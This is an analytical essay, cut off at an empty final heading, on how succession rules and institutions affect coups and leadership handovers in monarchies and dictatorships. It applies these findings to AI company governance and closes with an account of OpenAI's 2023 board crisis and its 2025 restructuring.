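A founder's death at an AI company probably resembles these cases more than it resembles a coup. Senior colleagues who have stayed until then have shares and positions to protect. They can also leave to work for a competitor, which a dictator's ministers usually cannot do.

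### Long-run survival and the quality of rulers

Primogeniture was also associated with the survival of states over centuries. Kokkonen and Sundell count 19 European states that practiced it throughout their existence, ten of which were still independent in 1800. Eight of the other nine lost their independence peacefully, mostly through dynastic unions, and only one, Mallorca, was conquered. None of the eleven states that used election or agnatic seniority throughout survived, and foreign powers conquered nine of them.

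Primogeniture at first raised a monarch's risk of losing the throne to a foreign enemy, and became an advantage only after 200 to 300 years. Kokkonen and Sundell suggest that it produced inexperienced and sometimes inept war leaders, but that the gains from internal peace eventually made up for this.

In some places, father-to-son succession did not last long enough for its gains to accumulate. Smith (2025), in *Storm from the Steppes*, compared more than 300 dynasties across Europe and Asia. Rulers stayed in power for just over 15 years on average in dynasties where sons succeeded fathers, compared with about six years in other dynasties. But father-to-son succession lasted only in regions sheltered from the cavalry armies of Inner Asia. In exposed regions, a realm's survival depended heavily on how well its ruler could command armies and build coalitions, which favored customs that let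 candidates fight for the throne.

If Smith is right that safe places kept the peaceful rule and dangerous places lost it, some of the nine-year difference between rulers may reflect geography. Smith's account also suggests that an organization will be tempted to give up an orderly rule when it faces outside threats. The directors of an AI company in a close race with competitors, for example, might prefer the most forceful candidate to the designated one, even if that meant a fight.

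### Do safe rulers adopt the rules?

All the comparisons so far are open to the objection, which Sharman develops for modern dictatorships, that rulers may name successors because the threat of a coup is already low. Rulers with successors would then stay in power longer than those without, even if naming a successor did nothing to protect them.

Sharman argues that the position of designated successor is among the most valuable things a ruler can give away. A ruler who controls the army can use the position to reward an ally or win over the leader of another party or ethnic group. A weak ruler can't do so safely, because anyone powerful enough to prop him up could also replace him. The position also directly benefits only one person, so it does less than broader concessions to stabilize a weak government.

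Meng expected the opposite. She argued that secure leaders don't need succession rules, and that leaders facing violent removal would be the ones to create them. If she is right, a simple comparison of leaders with and without rules understates how well the rules work, because the leaders who adopt them were in more danger to begin with. If secure leaders are the ones who adopt rules, the same comparison overstates how well they work.

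To find out, Sharman first estimated how likely a coup was in each country in each year, using a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts cases by a series of cutoffs, such as whether national income is above or below some level. Sharman grew 1,000 trees on 2,400 country-years (one country in one year) from 103 autocracies between 1961 and 2006. The most useful of the 23 variables were the leader's age, national income, population and the presence of a ruling party. Each tree learned from a random sample of the data and made predictions only for cases outside that sample, so the model couldn't simply memorize which years had coups.

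Given one country-year with a successful coup and one without, the model assigned the higher risk to the one with the coup 89% of the time. The usual rate for forecasts of rare political events is 80% to 85%.

Sharman then asked whether a country was more or less likely to have a vice president in years when its own coup risk was high. Comparing each country only with itself removes permanent differences between countries, such as colonial history. When the predicted risk of a coup rose by ten percentage points, the probability of having a vice president fell by 3.8 to 5.5 points. Only 20% of all country-years had a vice president. The result was statistically significant in all seven versions of the main analysis, and several other statistical methods gave results in the same direction.

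Coup risk within a country typically varied by only about five percentage points, but even that could mislead researchers. Sharman's published figures imply that the predicted risk was about two points lower in years when a country had a vice president than in years when it had none. Because the average risk was only 4%, a researcher who compared the two kinds of year might conclude that vice presidents cut the risk of a coup by nearly half, even if they had no effect.

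Zimbabwe fits his argument well. Mugabe created the vice presidency in 1987, at the height of his power, the same year he forced the main opposition party to merge with his own. The constitutional reforms that introduced the post also gave him almost complete control of the cabinet. A second vice presidency followed in 1990, and leaders of the absorbed party held it until 2013. Mugabe didn't rely on either post for protection. From 2004 he set pairs of possible successors against each other and kept the one closer to him outside the vice presidency. This worked until 2017, when he fired Emmerson Mnangagwa as vice president to clear the way for his wife, and the army sided with Mnangagwa.

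### How strong the objection is

Sharman shows that, within countries, having a vice president is associated with low coup risk. It is harder to show which causes which, and his own test has a version of the problem he finds in other people's tests. If vice presidents do deter coups, years with a vice president will have fewer coups, and a model trained on those coups may assign a low risk to whatever other conditions tend to accompany a vice president. Sharman left the vice presidency itself out of the model, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

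Coups also abolish vice presidencies. The junta that seized power in El Salvador in October 1979 suspended the post. Sharman points out that the country had no vice president for nearly all of 1980 and gained one that December, as the risk of a coup fell. The predicted risk was about 20% in 1979, 45% in 1980 and 11% in 1981. Because a coup had already emptied the post, the case is weak evidence about whether a ruler who fears a coup would choose to leave it empty.

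His measure also records whether somebody was vice president, but a constitution may name a prime minister, a legislative leader or a chief justice as successor instead. Sharman didn't test whether succession rules reduce coups. He argues only that the earlier findings may be spurious and need retesting. In a later paper, on succession and government borrowing, he still cites the finding that a designated successor can make coups less likely.

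His objection probably applies most strongly to Meng's result. A president strong enough to appoint a vice president safely may also leave behind a united government, in which case the transition would be peaceful more because of the president's strength than because of the constitution. The objection also applies to the difference that Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found between personalized and institutionalized regimes. It doesn't apply to their main finding, because they don't claim that a rule kept most regimes intact.

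Frantz and Stein anticipated the problem, and their method solves it if their instruments are valid. Sharman doesn't re-examine the instruments, but his evidence makes them more important because it suggests that comparisons made without them could be badly misleading.

Kokkonen and Sundell's study of depositions holds up better. They worried that only kings with consolidated power had adopted primogeniture, so they compared each state with itself over time, relying on the 12 that switched systems. By their own coding of depositions, the hazard of deposition was still 66% lower under primogeniture than under election, and by a narrower coding it was 79% lower. Having a parliament also appeared to protect kings in the wider comparison, but it made no clear difference within states.

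A state could still have adopted primogeniture just as its kings were growing stronger, in which case their strength might explain their safety. But most kings inherited their succession law from distant predecessors, and it's harder to see how the strength of the king who adopted a law would explain the safety of his great-great-grandson. A leader's own strength is harder to rule out as an explanation for modern presidents, because many of them can create, fill or empty the vice presidency themselves.

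The study of natural deaths and civil war has the most convincing design for isolating the effect of a handover. In an invented example, civil war breaks out in an elective monarchy in 2% of ordinary years and 8% of years in which a king dies naturally, while the figures for a hereditary monarchy are 1% and 2%. The hereditary monarchy is calmer in general, perhaps for reasons unrelated to its succession law. But a king's death quadruples the risk in the elective monarchy and only doubles it in the hereditary one. Another difference between the two could explain this only if it mattered mainly when a king dies.

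There is fairly good evidence that clear hereditary rules made handovers safer, and reasonable evidence that primogeniture protected kings. It is much less certain whether succession rules protect modern dictators. An AI company's position is closer to the dictator's, since its leaders can usually influence the rules they live under. If a company with a detailed succession plan turns out to be stable, the plan may be a sign of a secure founder and a cooperative board rather than the cause of its stability.

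### What a good rule would look like

An unambiguous succession rule has the best support. Succession wars declined as hereditary monarchy replaced election, which is a direct, though historical, test of whether having only one legitimate claimant helps. A clear rule helps the handover but can harm the incumbent, as it seems to have done under agnatic seniority.

Nobody has separately tested whether people need to know the rule in advance, because primogeniture identifies one heir and makes him known at the same time. It is reasonable to infer that they do, since colleagues can't coordinate on a rule they haven't heard of. But they may not need to know the successor's name in advance. Mexico's presidents followed a familiar procedure but withheld the name until late. A company could publish its procedure and leave a sealed name with the board, which would also have settled the deputy's claim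 in the opening example. The evidence for withholding the name comes from only one country, where the outgoing president was alive to announce his choice.

The idea that a rule should be hard to change during a crisis is also an inference, because none of these studies compared rules that were easy to amend with rules that were hard to amend. Kokkonen and Sundell note that kings who appointed their own heirs often changed their minds, and that this kind of uncertainty led to the Norman invasion of England in 1066. Mugabe lost his position because he changed his heir at the last minute. But making a rule hard to amend doesn't guarantee that people will follow it. When the presidents of Chad, Togo and Uzbekistan died, someone other than the constitutional successor took over. In Chad and Togo, it was the president's son.

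The evidence is divided on whether the heir should have little independent force. The comparison between primogeniture and agnatic seniority supports choosing an heir who has time to wait, but not necessarily a weak one. Meng's results suggest that a successor with no resources will have trouble taking over. An AI company could reconcile the two findings by giving the successor almost no access to the system while the chief executive is in place, and full access as soon as the board confirms a vacancy. This is an untested inference. It relies on the company's ability to transfer access rights to a deputy immediately, which a president can't do with an army's loyalty.

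## How institutions survive the departure of their leaders

A succession rule identifies the next leader but can't make anyone accept that person. Once the old leader has gone, the rule depends on people with the power and a reason to defend it. Institutionalization means replacing personal discretion with rules and offices that bind the leader and outlast the leader's tenure. *Constraining Dictatorship* (Meng, 2020) argues that such rules work by strengthening other members of the elite. A vice president or defense minister has resources and followers, and would probably lose them if the regime collapsed. Having someone in such an office also lets the rest of the elite know whom to rally around if the leader breaks a promise.

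### Tanzania and Guinea

After independence, Tanzania and Guinea had very similar formal institutions. Each had a single ruling party, an assembly that met regularly, and elections on the timetable in its constitution. Tanzania's founding president, Julius Nyerere, retired in 1985 and his chosen successor took over, and the same party still governs. Guinea's founding president, Ahmed Sékou Touré, died suddenly in 1984, before the elite had finished planning the succession. The army seized power, disbanded the party, dissolved the assembly and abolished the constitution.

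Meng attributes the difference to how far each president shared power. Tanzania's constitution eventually limited presidents to two terms and made the vice president the successor if a president died. Presidents filled the main cabinet posts and seldom replaced their vice presidents, who had time to build a following. Guinea's constitution had no term limit and no clear procedure for succession. Touré governed without a prime minister or a defense minister for more than half his time in office, and the defense ministers he appointed lasted less than three years on average. The party publicized his ideas and the assembly approved his bills. When Touré died, his prime minister, Louis Lansana Béavogui, became interim president, but the army overthrew him within days.

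Simply having a party or a legislature can't explain why some dictatorships outlast their founders, because most dictatorships have both. Between 1946 and 2008, autocracies had a ruling party 87% of the time, a legislature 85% of the time and a constitution 93% of the time. Yet 61% of ruling parties did not last more than a year after the founding leader died or left. Meng (2019) concludes in *Ruling Parties in Authoritarian Regimes* that strong parties are much rarer than scholars usually assume.

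Meng's finding seems to conflict with Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's finding that 87% of regimes were intact the year after a dictator died in office. But Meng counts parties rather than regimes, looks only at founders, and includes founders removed by coups. Even when the founder left without violence, only 58% of parties survived.

### Why a leader would accept limits

A leader who creates an office can usually abolish it, so it isn't obvious why offering one would reassure rivals. Meng answers this in *Accessing the State* (2019) with a two-period bargaining model. A leader and one rival, who represents the rest of the elite, divide a prize worth 1 in each period. The leader makes an offer, and the rival accepts it or fights. Fighting leaves only a fraction σ of the prize. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes what is left of both prizes, so fighting is worth 2σp₁ to a rival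 who would win with probability p₁.

If the rival accepts the first offer, x₁, his chance of winning in the second period could be anything from 0 to a maximum p̄, with every value equally likely. The leader will then offer him only what fighting would be worth, which averages σp̄/2. He therefore accepts the first offer only if

x₁ + σp̄/2 ≥ 2σp₁

Suppose σ and p̄ are both 0.9 and the leader is in serious trouble, with p₁ at 0.85. Fighting is worth 1.53 to the rival. If the leader gives him the whole first prize, he can expect only 1.405 in total, so he fights. Promising him more later won't help, because once the leader recovered her strength, she would have no reason to keep the promise.

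She can, however, make him stronger in future, for instance by putting him in charge of the army. In the model, this raises the lowest value his second-period chance can take from 0 to g. He now accepts the whole first prize, provided that

g ≥ 4p₁ − 2/σ − p̄

The right-hand side is about 0.28 here. The leader can expect 0.47 if she gives up this much power and 0.27 if she fights, so she gives it up. With the same σ and p̄, a leader whose p₁ is below about 0.78 can buy the rival off with transfers alone, so she has no reason to accept any limits.

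In the formula, g falls as p̄ rises, so a leader who will probably be weak in future has less need to give power away, because her rivals already expect to be strong. The leader who must concede most is weak today but likely to be strong tomorrow. The founder of an AI company could be in this position if she needs her engineers now but expects the company's own models to replace them. Engineers who understood this would put little value on a promise to consult them later, and should ask for a share of custody while they are still hard to replace.

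The model assumes that the leader can't take the concession back. In *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) describe the difficulty of making such a commitment as a Catch-22. Where institutions are weak, the ruler can easily undo a concession, and rivals who know this won't accept it. They may instead insist on keeping their own soldiers to defend the bargain, but those soldiers could also overthrow the ruler. The crown-prince problem is one case of this difficulty.

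Meng and colleagues also distinguish sharing power from sharing spoils. Saudi Arabia gives its citizens well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of politics, but the jobs don't help them hold the government to the bargain. Stock grants at an AI company are similar if they carry no votes or control over the system. A company has an advantage over a dictatorship because courts its founder doesn't control can enforce some of its promises. Even undemocratic governments sometimes obey such courts. In 1944 the US Supreme Court struck down whites-only primary elections, and the one-party state governments of the South could not risk defying it outright.

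### What Meng measured in Africa

To test the theory, Meng collected data on 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1960 to 2010. She recorded whether the constitution limited the president's terms and set out a procedure for succession. She also recorded whether presidents appointed people to powerful posts, such as vice president and defense minister, and how stable those appointments were. In a review of *Constraining Dictatorship*, Wescott (2021) considers these measures a strength of the book because they don't rely on experts' opinions about whether a party is strong.

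Leaders who adopted succession procedures usually did so in their first year, and later governments rarely repealed them. According to Wescott's summary of the results, institutionalized regimes lasted longer, faced fewer coup attempts and were much more likely to have peaceful successions. Term limits made much less difference. Meng attributes this to their not identifying an heir. If a president stays past the limit, the loss is spread among everyone who might have hoped for the job, whereas a named successor loses a promised position and has the means to object.

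*Constraining Dictatorship* finds that initially weak leaders who accepted constraints faced fewer coup attempts and stayed in office longer than weak leaders who didn't. It finds no effect on stability for initially strong leaders.

Deciding which leaders were strong is difficult. Meng's strong group includes heroes of independence, leaders with oil revenue and leaders who took power in coups. Including coup leaders is debatable, since half of the leaders in Zhu's data who entered office irregularly also left irregularly. Wojtanik, another reviewer, points to Nyerere in Tanzania and Jomo Kenyatta in Kenya, powerful independence leaders who should have avoided constraints under Meng's theory. Both adopted succession rules and filled the vice presidency and the defense ministry. Tanzania therefore supports Meng's claim about the effects of constraints but counts against her claim about which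 leaders adopt them.

### Organizations older than the leader

A leader has less influence over an organization that chose him than over one he built. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (Brownlee, 2007) studied 258 non-monarchical dictators since the Second World War, all of whom had ruled for at least three years, according to *The Logic of Hereditary Rule*. Elites that had never chosen a ruler through a party accepted the ruler's son as heir apparent, but where the ruler had himself risen through a party, his successor usually came from the party too.

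Brownlee reads this as support for Tullock's idea that elites outside the ruling family accept the ruler's son as his successor to avoid fighting among themselves. A party that has chosen a leader before gives them another way to avoid that fight. By analogy, a board that recruited its chief executive has some practice at choosing the next one, while directors picked by a founder may have none.

Meng and colleagues write that parties created by sitting presidents are typically personal instruments, while parties that predate the regime have their own base. *The Autocratic Ruling Parties Dataset*, which covers the whole world from 1940 to 2015, gives more hopeful results than Meng's figures on founders. Sitting dictators did not create most ruling parties, and the dataset's analysis confirms that ruling parties stabilize autocracies. An older party is not necessarily strong, though, because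 a leader can take it over and remove rivals from it.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), trace a dictatorship's later politics to the group that first seized power. In a disciplined army, many officers command armed men, so together they can credibly threaten to remove a dictator who ignores them. To get him to consult them, they must also be able to promise that he will be safe if he does. Officers in a divided army can't promise this, because their own subordinates might attempt a coup anyway. A dictator surrounded by such officers has less reason to consult anyone, which leaves more room for personal rule. Divided staff at an AI company could have the same trouble bargaining with a chief executive, even if each of them could do great damage.

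### Which coups institutions deter

A reshuffling coup replaces the leader but keeps the ruling group in power, while a regime-change coup removes both. In 1970, Argentina's generals replaced one of their own with another, and the same group went on choosing the country's leaders. In 1994, Gambian soldiers overthrew the ruling party and ended its control over who led the country.

Kim and Sudduth argue in *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships* (2021) that parties and legislatures should deter only reshuffling coups, which replace the leader but keep the ruling group in power. Members of that group can use party meetings to watch the leader, influence policy and settle who comes next, so they have less need of force. Officers outside the group can't use those meetings to remove it from power. They may also resent the benefits that party members receive, which could offset whatever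 deterrence the party's popular support provides.

The data cover 118 countries from 1946 to 2010 and include 117 attempted reshuffling coups and 193 attempted regime-change coups. A party that supported the regime was associated with a fall in the yearly probability of a reshuffling attempt from 3.9% to 1.9%. The association was strongest for parties whose executive committees could disagree with the leader about policy. Legislatures that contained only the regime's own people were also associated with fewer reshuffling attempts, but legislatures with elected opposition members had no clear effect. No kind of party or legislature had a statistically significant effect on regime-change coups.

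The second result is weaker than it sounds. Kim and Sudduth call an effect negligible if they can rule out that it cuts the usual rate of regime-change coups by about 80%, which is a very lenient standard. Their published estimate for parties is compatible with anything from 40% lower odds of such a coup to slightly higher odds. We can fairly conclude that institutions deter insiders more reliably than outsiders, but not that they have no effect on outsiders.

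At an AI company, a board with real powers might reduce senior executives' temptation to seize control, because it gives them a lawful way to replace a bad chief executive. It would do much less to deter an employee who has access to the model weights, rejects the company's whole leadership and has no prospect of joining it.

### How peaceful alternation becomes a habit

Departing leaders face a harder task in democracies, where they must hand power to an opponent rather than a colleague. In *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states*, Przeworski (2014) examined more than 3,000 elections since 1788 and found that such handovers were rare but tended to continue once a country had managed the first. His 2015 figures cover periods between 1820 and 2008 in which a country held elections without a constitutional breakdown. They show how many of these periods reached each number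 of alternations (changes of the party in office) and how many broke down before the next one.

| Alternations so far | Periods that got this far | Broke down before the next | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 423 | 214 | 51% |
| 1 | 156 | 26 | 17% |
| 2 | 102 | 13 | 13% |
| 3 | 72 | 5 | 7% |
| 4 | 42 | 4 | 10% |
| 5 | 28 | 1 | 4% |
| 6 | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| More than 6 | 18 | 0 | 0% |

In his LSE article, Przeworski estimates that a country becomes immune to breakdown between its fifth and ninth alternation. He thinks each alternation makes the next more likely. One plausible reason is that a party which has lost office and later won it back has good evidence that waiting works. In the earlier formula for a plotter's choice, this raises the party's estimate of q, the chance of getting power peacefully.

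The same pattern could appear even if experience with alternation never made a country less likely to break down. Imagine 100 countries, half of them sturdy, with a 5% chance of breaking down before each alternation, and half fragile, with a 90% chance. About 48% of the countries break down before their first alternation. About 13% of the remaining countries break down before their second, and about 6% of those still left break down before their third. The rate falls only because the fragile countries drop out early. The real decline probably reflects both habit and selection, and the table can't show how much is due to each.

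Both explanations imply that the first handover is the most informative one. Meng quotes the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who wrote in 1968 that an organization's adaptability is "still in doubt" while its first leaders remain. By that standard, a company still run by its founders has not yet shown that it can adapt, however detailed its rules are.

### Leaders who refuse to leave

Succession rules can also fail because the incumbent refuses to leave office. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu 2024) counts 83 autocoup attempts between 1945 and 2023, of which 64 succeeded. Zhu's other count finds 106 attempts over a slightly shorter period. The lower count probably uses a stricter definition, which excludes leaders who took over the powers of other branches of government without extending their time in office. About four in five attempts succeeded in both counts.

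Autocoups were significantly more common where one person already held a great deal of executive power, as in presidential democracies and personalist dictatorships. The dominant leaders who most need to be restrained by term limits are therefore the best placed to escape them. In a 1992 autocoup, Peru's president Alberto Fujimori dissolved Congress, suspended the constitution and ruled by decree.

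Autocoups also seem to do more lasting damage than ordinary coups. Zhu used Polity V, a standard index of how democratic a country's institutions are, to compare each country with itself over time. Scores fell sharply after ordinary coups but typically recovered within two years, whereas after autocoups they were still lower two years later. A likely reason is that a junta often promises elections to win acceptance, while a leader who has just abolished a term limit claims that nothing irregular has happened.

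An incumbent may not need to break the law to stay in power. China's ruling party spent decades building rules for orderly succession. Kim and Sudduth describe how, under Deng Xiaoping, its leading bodies began to meet on fixed schedules and its general secretary had to report to them. The legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and Xi Jinping began a third term in 2023. The amendment followed the proper procedure, but the legislators who voted for it were in no position to refuse.

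Przeworski remains fairly optimistic about democracies. In *Professor Przeworski*, an interview with Gultasli, he says that people may tolerate small transgressions but major violations of democratic rules eventually meet resistance. An incumbent who understands this will prefer small steps. At an AI company, these might be a one-year extension of the founder's special voting rights, then a change in how the company appoints directors, neither serious enough on its own to make anyone resign.

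### Whether institutions cause the stability

Institutions and stability could be associated because they share a common cause. Suppose a country's regional leaders are too powerful for the president to dismiss. They will obtain cabinet posts, and they will also be able to hold the country together when the president dies. In a neighboring country, the president has crushed every rival, the cabinet is empty, and the regime collapses when he dies. A researcher who compared the two might credit the cabinet posts for stability that came from the regional leaders' power.

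Meng's theory is that leaders accept constraints because of the balance of power when they take office, which makes this objection hard to avoid. Comparing weak leaders only with other weak leaders helps, but those who shared power may have had rivals who could be trusted to keep a bargain, while those who didn't may have faced rivals who would have attacked anyway. Kim and Sudduth matched country-years on factors including income, population, the leader's military background and the time since the last coup, but they acknowledge that matching can't account for unmeasured differences. They also note that insecure dictators may be the ones who create parties, which would bias the results in the opposite direction. The same might be true of succession rules.

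A leader's long tenure doesn't show that institutions are strong either. In Meng's model, both strong leaders who concede nothing and weak leaders who concede a lot keep power. Félix Houphouët-Boigny led Côte d'Ivoire from independence in 1960 until 1993 and left important posts, including the vice presidency, vacant. Zhu found that leaders of dominant-party regimes faced a lower risk of removal than leaders of military or personalist ones, but a party may be dominant because its members were already united, and that unity could explain the lower risk.

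There is also direct evidence that other people's power can constrain a leader without any formal rule. *In the Shadows of Great Men* finds that dictators have more trouble consolidating power when influential former leaders are still around. The effect is clearest in the dictators' ability to appoint and dismiss senior officials and officers unilaterally. This constraint isn't written in a constitution, and it ends when the former leader dies. A retired founder who still has the staff's loyalty might restrain a successor in the same way, and this wouldn't appear in the company's charter.

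A rule with force of its own should keep working after the balance of power that produced it changes. Cameroon shows how hard it is to judge whether a rule has such force. Its first president, Ahmadou Ahidjo, was unpopular when he took office. According to Meng, he gave cabinet posts to other regions' leaders to win their support. In 1975 he made Paul Biya prime minister and therefore his constitutional successor. Biya held the post until Ahidjo retired in 1982, then became president. Meng considers this a model of institutionalized rule.

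Geddes and colleagues treat the same handover from Ahidjo to Biya as the start of a new regime. Ahidjo's coalition had included many regions and ethnic groups, although it favored northern Muslims like himself. Biya, a southern Christian, soon began to concentrate power in his own small ethnic group at the expense of the coalition he had inherited. Under the succession rule, the rightful successor took office without a fight, but the rule did not protect the people who had shared power under Ahidjo. An AI company could have an equally orderly succession, and within two years the new chief executive could replace everyone who was supposed to hold the position in check.

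## The removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four directors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. They had the legal authority to do so, and nobody had the authority to overrule them. Four days later they agreed to take him back, and three of the four gave up their board seats.

### What the board decided

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every area, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, but the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organization. A nonprofit has no stockholders, so Microsoft and the subsidiary's other investors couldn't vote the directors out.

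The board had six members. Two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who was both the company's president and the board's chair. The others were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. A majority required four votes, so without Altman or Brockman, all of the other four had to agree.

Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula One race when Sutskever told him on a video call that he was fired, according to 凤凰网's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on Karen Hao's book about the company. In a statement posted that day (OpenAI, 2023), the board wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. The board named the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive and predicted a "seamless transition".

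| Date in 2023 | Chief executive | Events |
|---|---|---|
| November 17 | Altman, then Murati | The board dismisses Altman and removes Brockman as chair; Brockman resigns as president |
| November 17–19 | Murati | Murati works to bring both men back |
| November 19–21 | Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch | Microsoft announces that it has hired Altman and Brockman; staff publish a letter demanding Altman's return |
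| November 21 | Shear's term ends | OpenAI announces an agreement in principle for Altman to return |
| November 29 | Altman | OpenAI formally confirms his return and a new board |

Murati, the board's first choice of successor, took Altman's side. 凤凰网 reports that she had earlier complained to the directors about how he managed the company, but *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* says she championed his reinstatement while she held his job. She was then the first person to sign the staff letter. Sutskever, one of the four directors left on the board, also signed it, but the other three could still have outvoted him.

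Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, chaired the new board. Its other members were Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. Microsoft got a seat as a non-voting observer, according to WRAL TechWire.

### Why a lawful dismissal failed

The directors never lost their legal authority. No court ordered them to reinstate Altman, and Microsoft had no vote. They could have kept appointing chief executives, but they couldn't force employees to stay and work under them. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes the reversal to an employee revolt and pressure from investors, but adds that people still dispute exactly what happened.

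OpenAI's directors could announce their decision on the company's website, much as coup plotters use a radio station. But they had told almost nobody beforehand, and their one vague sentence about candor gave employees little reason to side with them. When the staff letter appeared with Murati's name at the top, each employee could see that colleagues were siding against the board.

The board's secrecy is understandable, because a board that warns its investors and senior managers also risks warning the chief executive, who can then organize against it. Plotters in an army have the same problem, since they need secrecy until they act and widespread support immediately afterward.

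Microsoft's offer probably mattered a great deal as well. It gave Altman and Brockman a new AI department to run, so employees who walked out had an obvious place to go. Suppose employees faced the same figures as the officer in the earlier example, 10 to gain and 50 to lose, but anyone who signed the letter and lost could move to Microsoft, reducing the loss to 5. Signing would then be worthwhile if Altman had more than a 20% chance of returning, instead of 50%. A loss of 50 is too high for an office dispute, but a safe way out makes rebellion more attractive whatever the exact figures.

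### The review and the former directors

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected the dismissal to destabilize the company.

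WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible, because a board can dismiss an executive without being obliged to. The second finding is therefore weak evidence of whether the directors' decision was reasonable. Based on the review, the new board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat.

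Toner and McCauley gave a harsher account. Techlife News' *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN AFTER INVESTIGATION* (2024) quotes a joint statement in which they said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". This fits WilmerHale's finding about trust. The disagreement is over how serious the conduct was, and outsiders can't settle it from a summary that Altman's own company released.

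### How far it resembled a coup

Both the dismissal and the reinstatement were lawful, so neither was a coup, although people often call the dismissal a boardroom coup. Nobody used force. The directors who lost gave up unpaid influence rather than their freedom or their lives. Employees could resign, whereas soldiers who walk out may go to prison for desertion. Both sides could also have gone to court, although a lawsuit could not have decided much in four days.

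The episode resembled a coup in how people chose sides. Staff, investors and even one of the directors acted on what they expected others to do, and the board's legal authority didn't settle the outcome. The aftermath was similar in one respect too. Incumbents often gain power by surviving a coup attempt, and when Altman returned as chief executive, three of the directors who had removed him were no longer on the board. But he went more than three months without a board seat himself, which few dictators would have accepted after surviving a coup.

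### The founders' dispute of 2017

The threat to resign worked in 2023, but two of OpenAI's founders had predicted in 2017 that it would not always be enough. The founders had realized that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and they were negotiating over a new for-profit company. Elon Musk, who was then funding OpenAI, wanted a majority of the shares and to be chief executive. OpenAI (2024) published emails from the negotiation while Musk was suing it, so it had a motive to choose ones that made him look bad, but they include his own proposal for the board.

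Musk wanted the right to appoint four directors, with three more seats for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as the board grew. On a board of 16, he would have had a quarter of the votes. But adding or removing a director would have required the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, so Musk could have kept his four-to-three majority for as long as he liked by having any two of his appointees block new members.

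On September 20, Sutskever and Brockman objected in an email that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave, but they argued that once OpenAI was on track to build AGI, "the company will be much more important than any individual". They also told Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgment and didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive. Musk ended the talks nine minutes later and left the board the following February.

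Sutskever and Brockman were writing about leaving at a later stage, when a company has a system so valuable that it can do without its founders. The events of 2023 don't prove them wrong, because OpenAI had not reached that stage and still needed people to build the next model. If AI systems take over that work, a mass resignation might not bring back a removed chief executive.

The 2017 negotiation came up again when Musk's lawsuit went to trial in 2026. Altman testified on May 12 that when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, Musk said he hadn't thought about it much, "but maybe I should pass it to my children" (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports the testimony in slightly different words. Altman was recalling an offhand remark that his opponent in the lawsuit made nine years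 earlier, so his testimony is weak evidence that Musk had a plan. But it suggests that the founders negotiated for weeks over who would control AGI before anyone had worked out who would inherit that control.

Altman also testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but wouldn't commit to that in a contract. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Altman said he doubted Musk would ever step back because, in his experience, the leaders of successful startups rarely give up power. This is the commitment problem in Meng's model, and it applies to Altman too. Musk asked the court to replace Altman as chief executive, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial* (2026). Altman still held the post in November 2026.

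### The redesign of 2025

OpenAI's for-profit business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through special Class N shares, although it owns only 26% of the company's equity. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the terms on which the state agreed not to object to the restructuring.

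As long as the foundation holds the Class N shares, its board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The foundation's board can also remove them, though the memorandum doesn't describe that power as exclusive. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or issue other shares that carry votes for directors (with an exception for some acquisitions). An investor who bought most of the equity would therefore not get control of the company's board.

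The foundation's directors can give up the Class N shares. They must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control or to any material reduction in the shares' rights. This gives the state time to investigate and perhaps go to court, but the memorandum doesn't give it a veto. The notice requirement doesn't cover the dismissal of a chief executive, so a repeat of 2023 could be over before the attorney general was notified. Delaware's separate terms require advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which may or may not cover a dismissal.

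The company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. This is stricter than Delaware's usual rule for public benefit corporations, which requires directors to balance competing interests. The foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. When OpenAI first set up this committee, Altman was a member and it could only make recommendations (OpenAI, 2024).

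The chief executive still makes the ordinary decisions. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's procedure for judging whether a model is safe enough to release, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker explains that Altman or a designated alternative then makes the final decision. The committee can intervene, but unless it knows enough to object, the chief executive's decision to release a model stands.

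### How the new powers have worked

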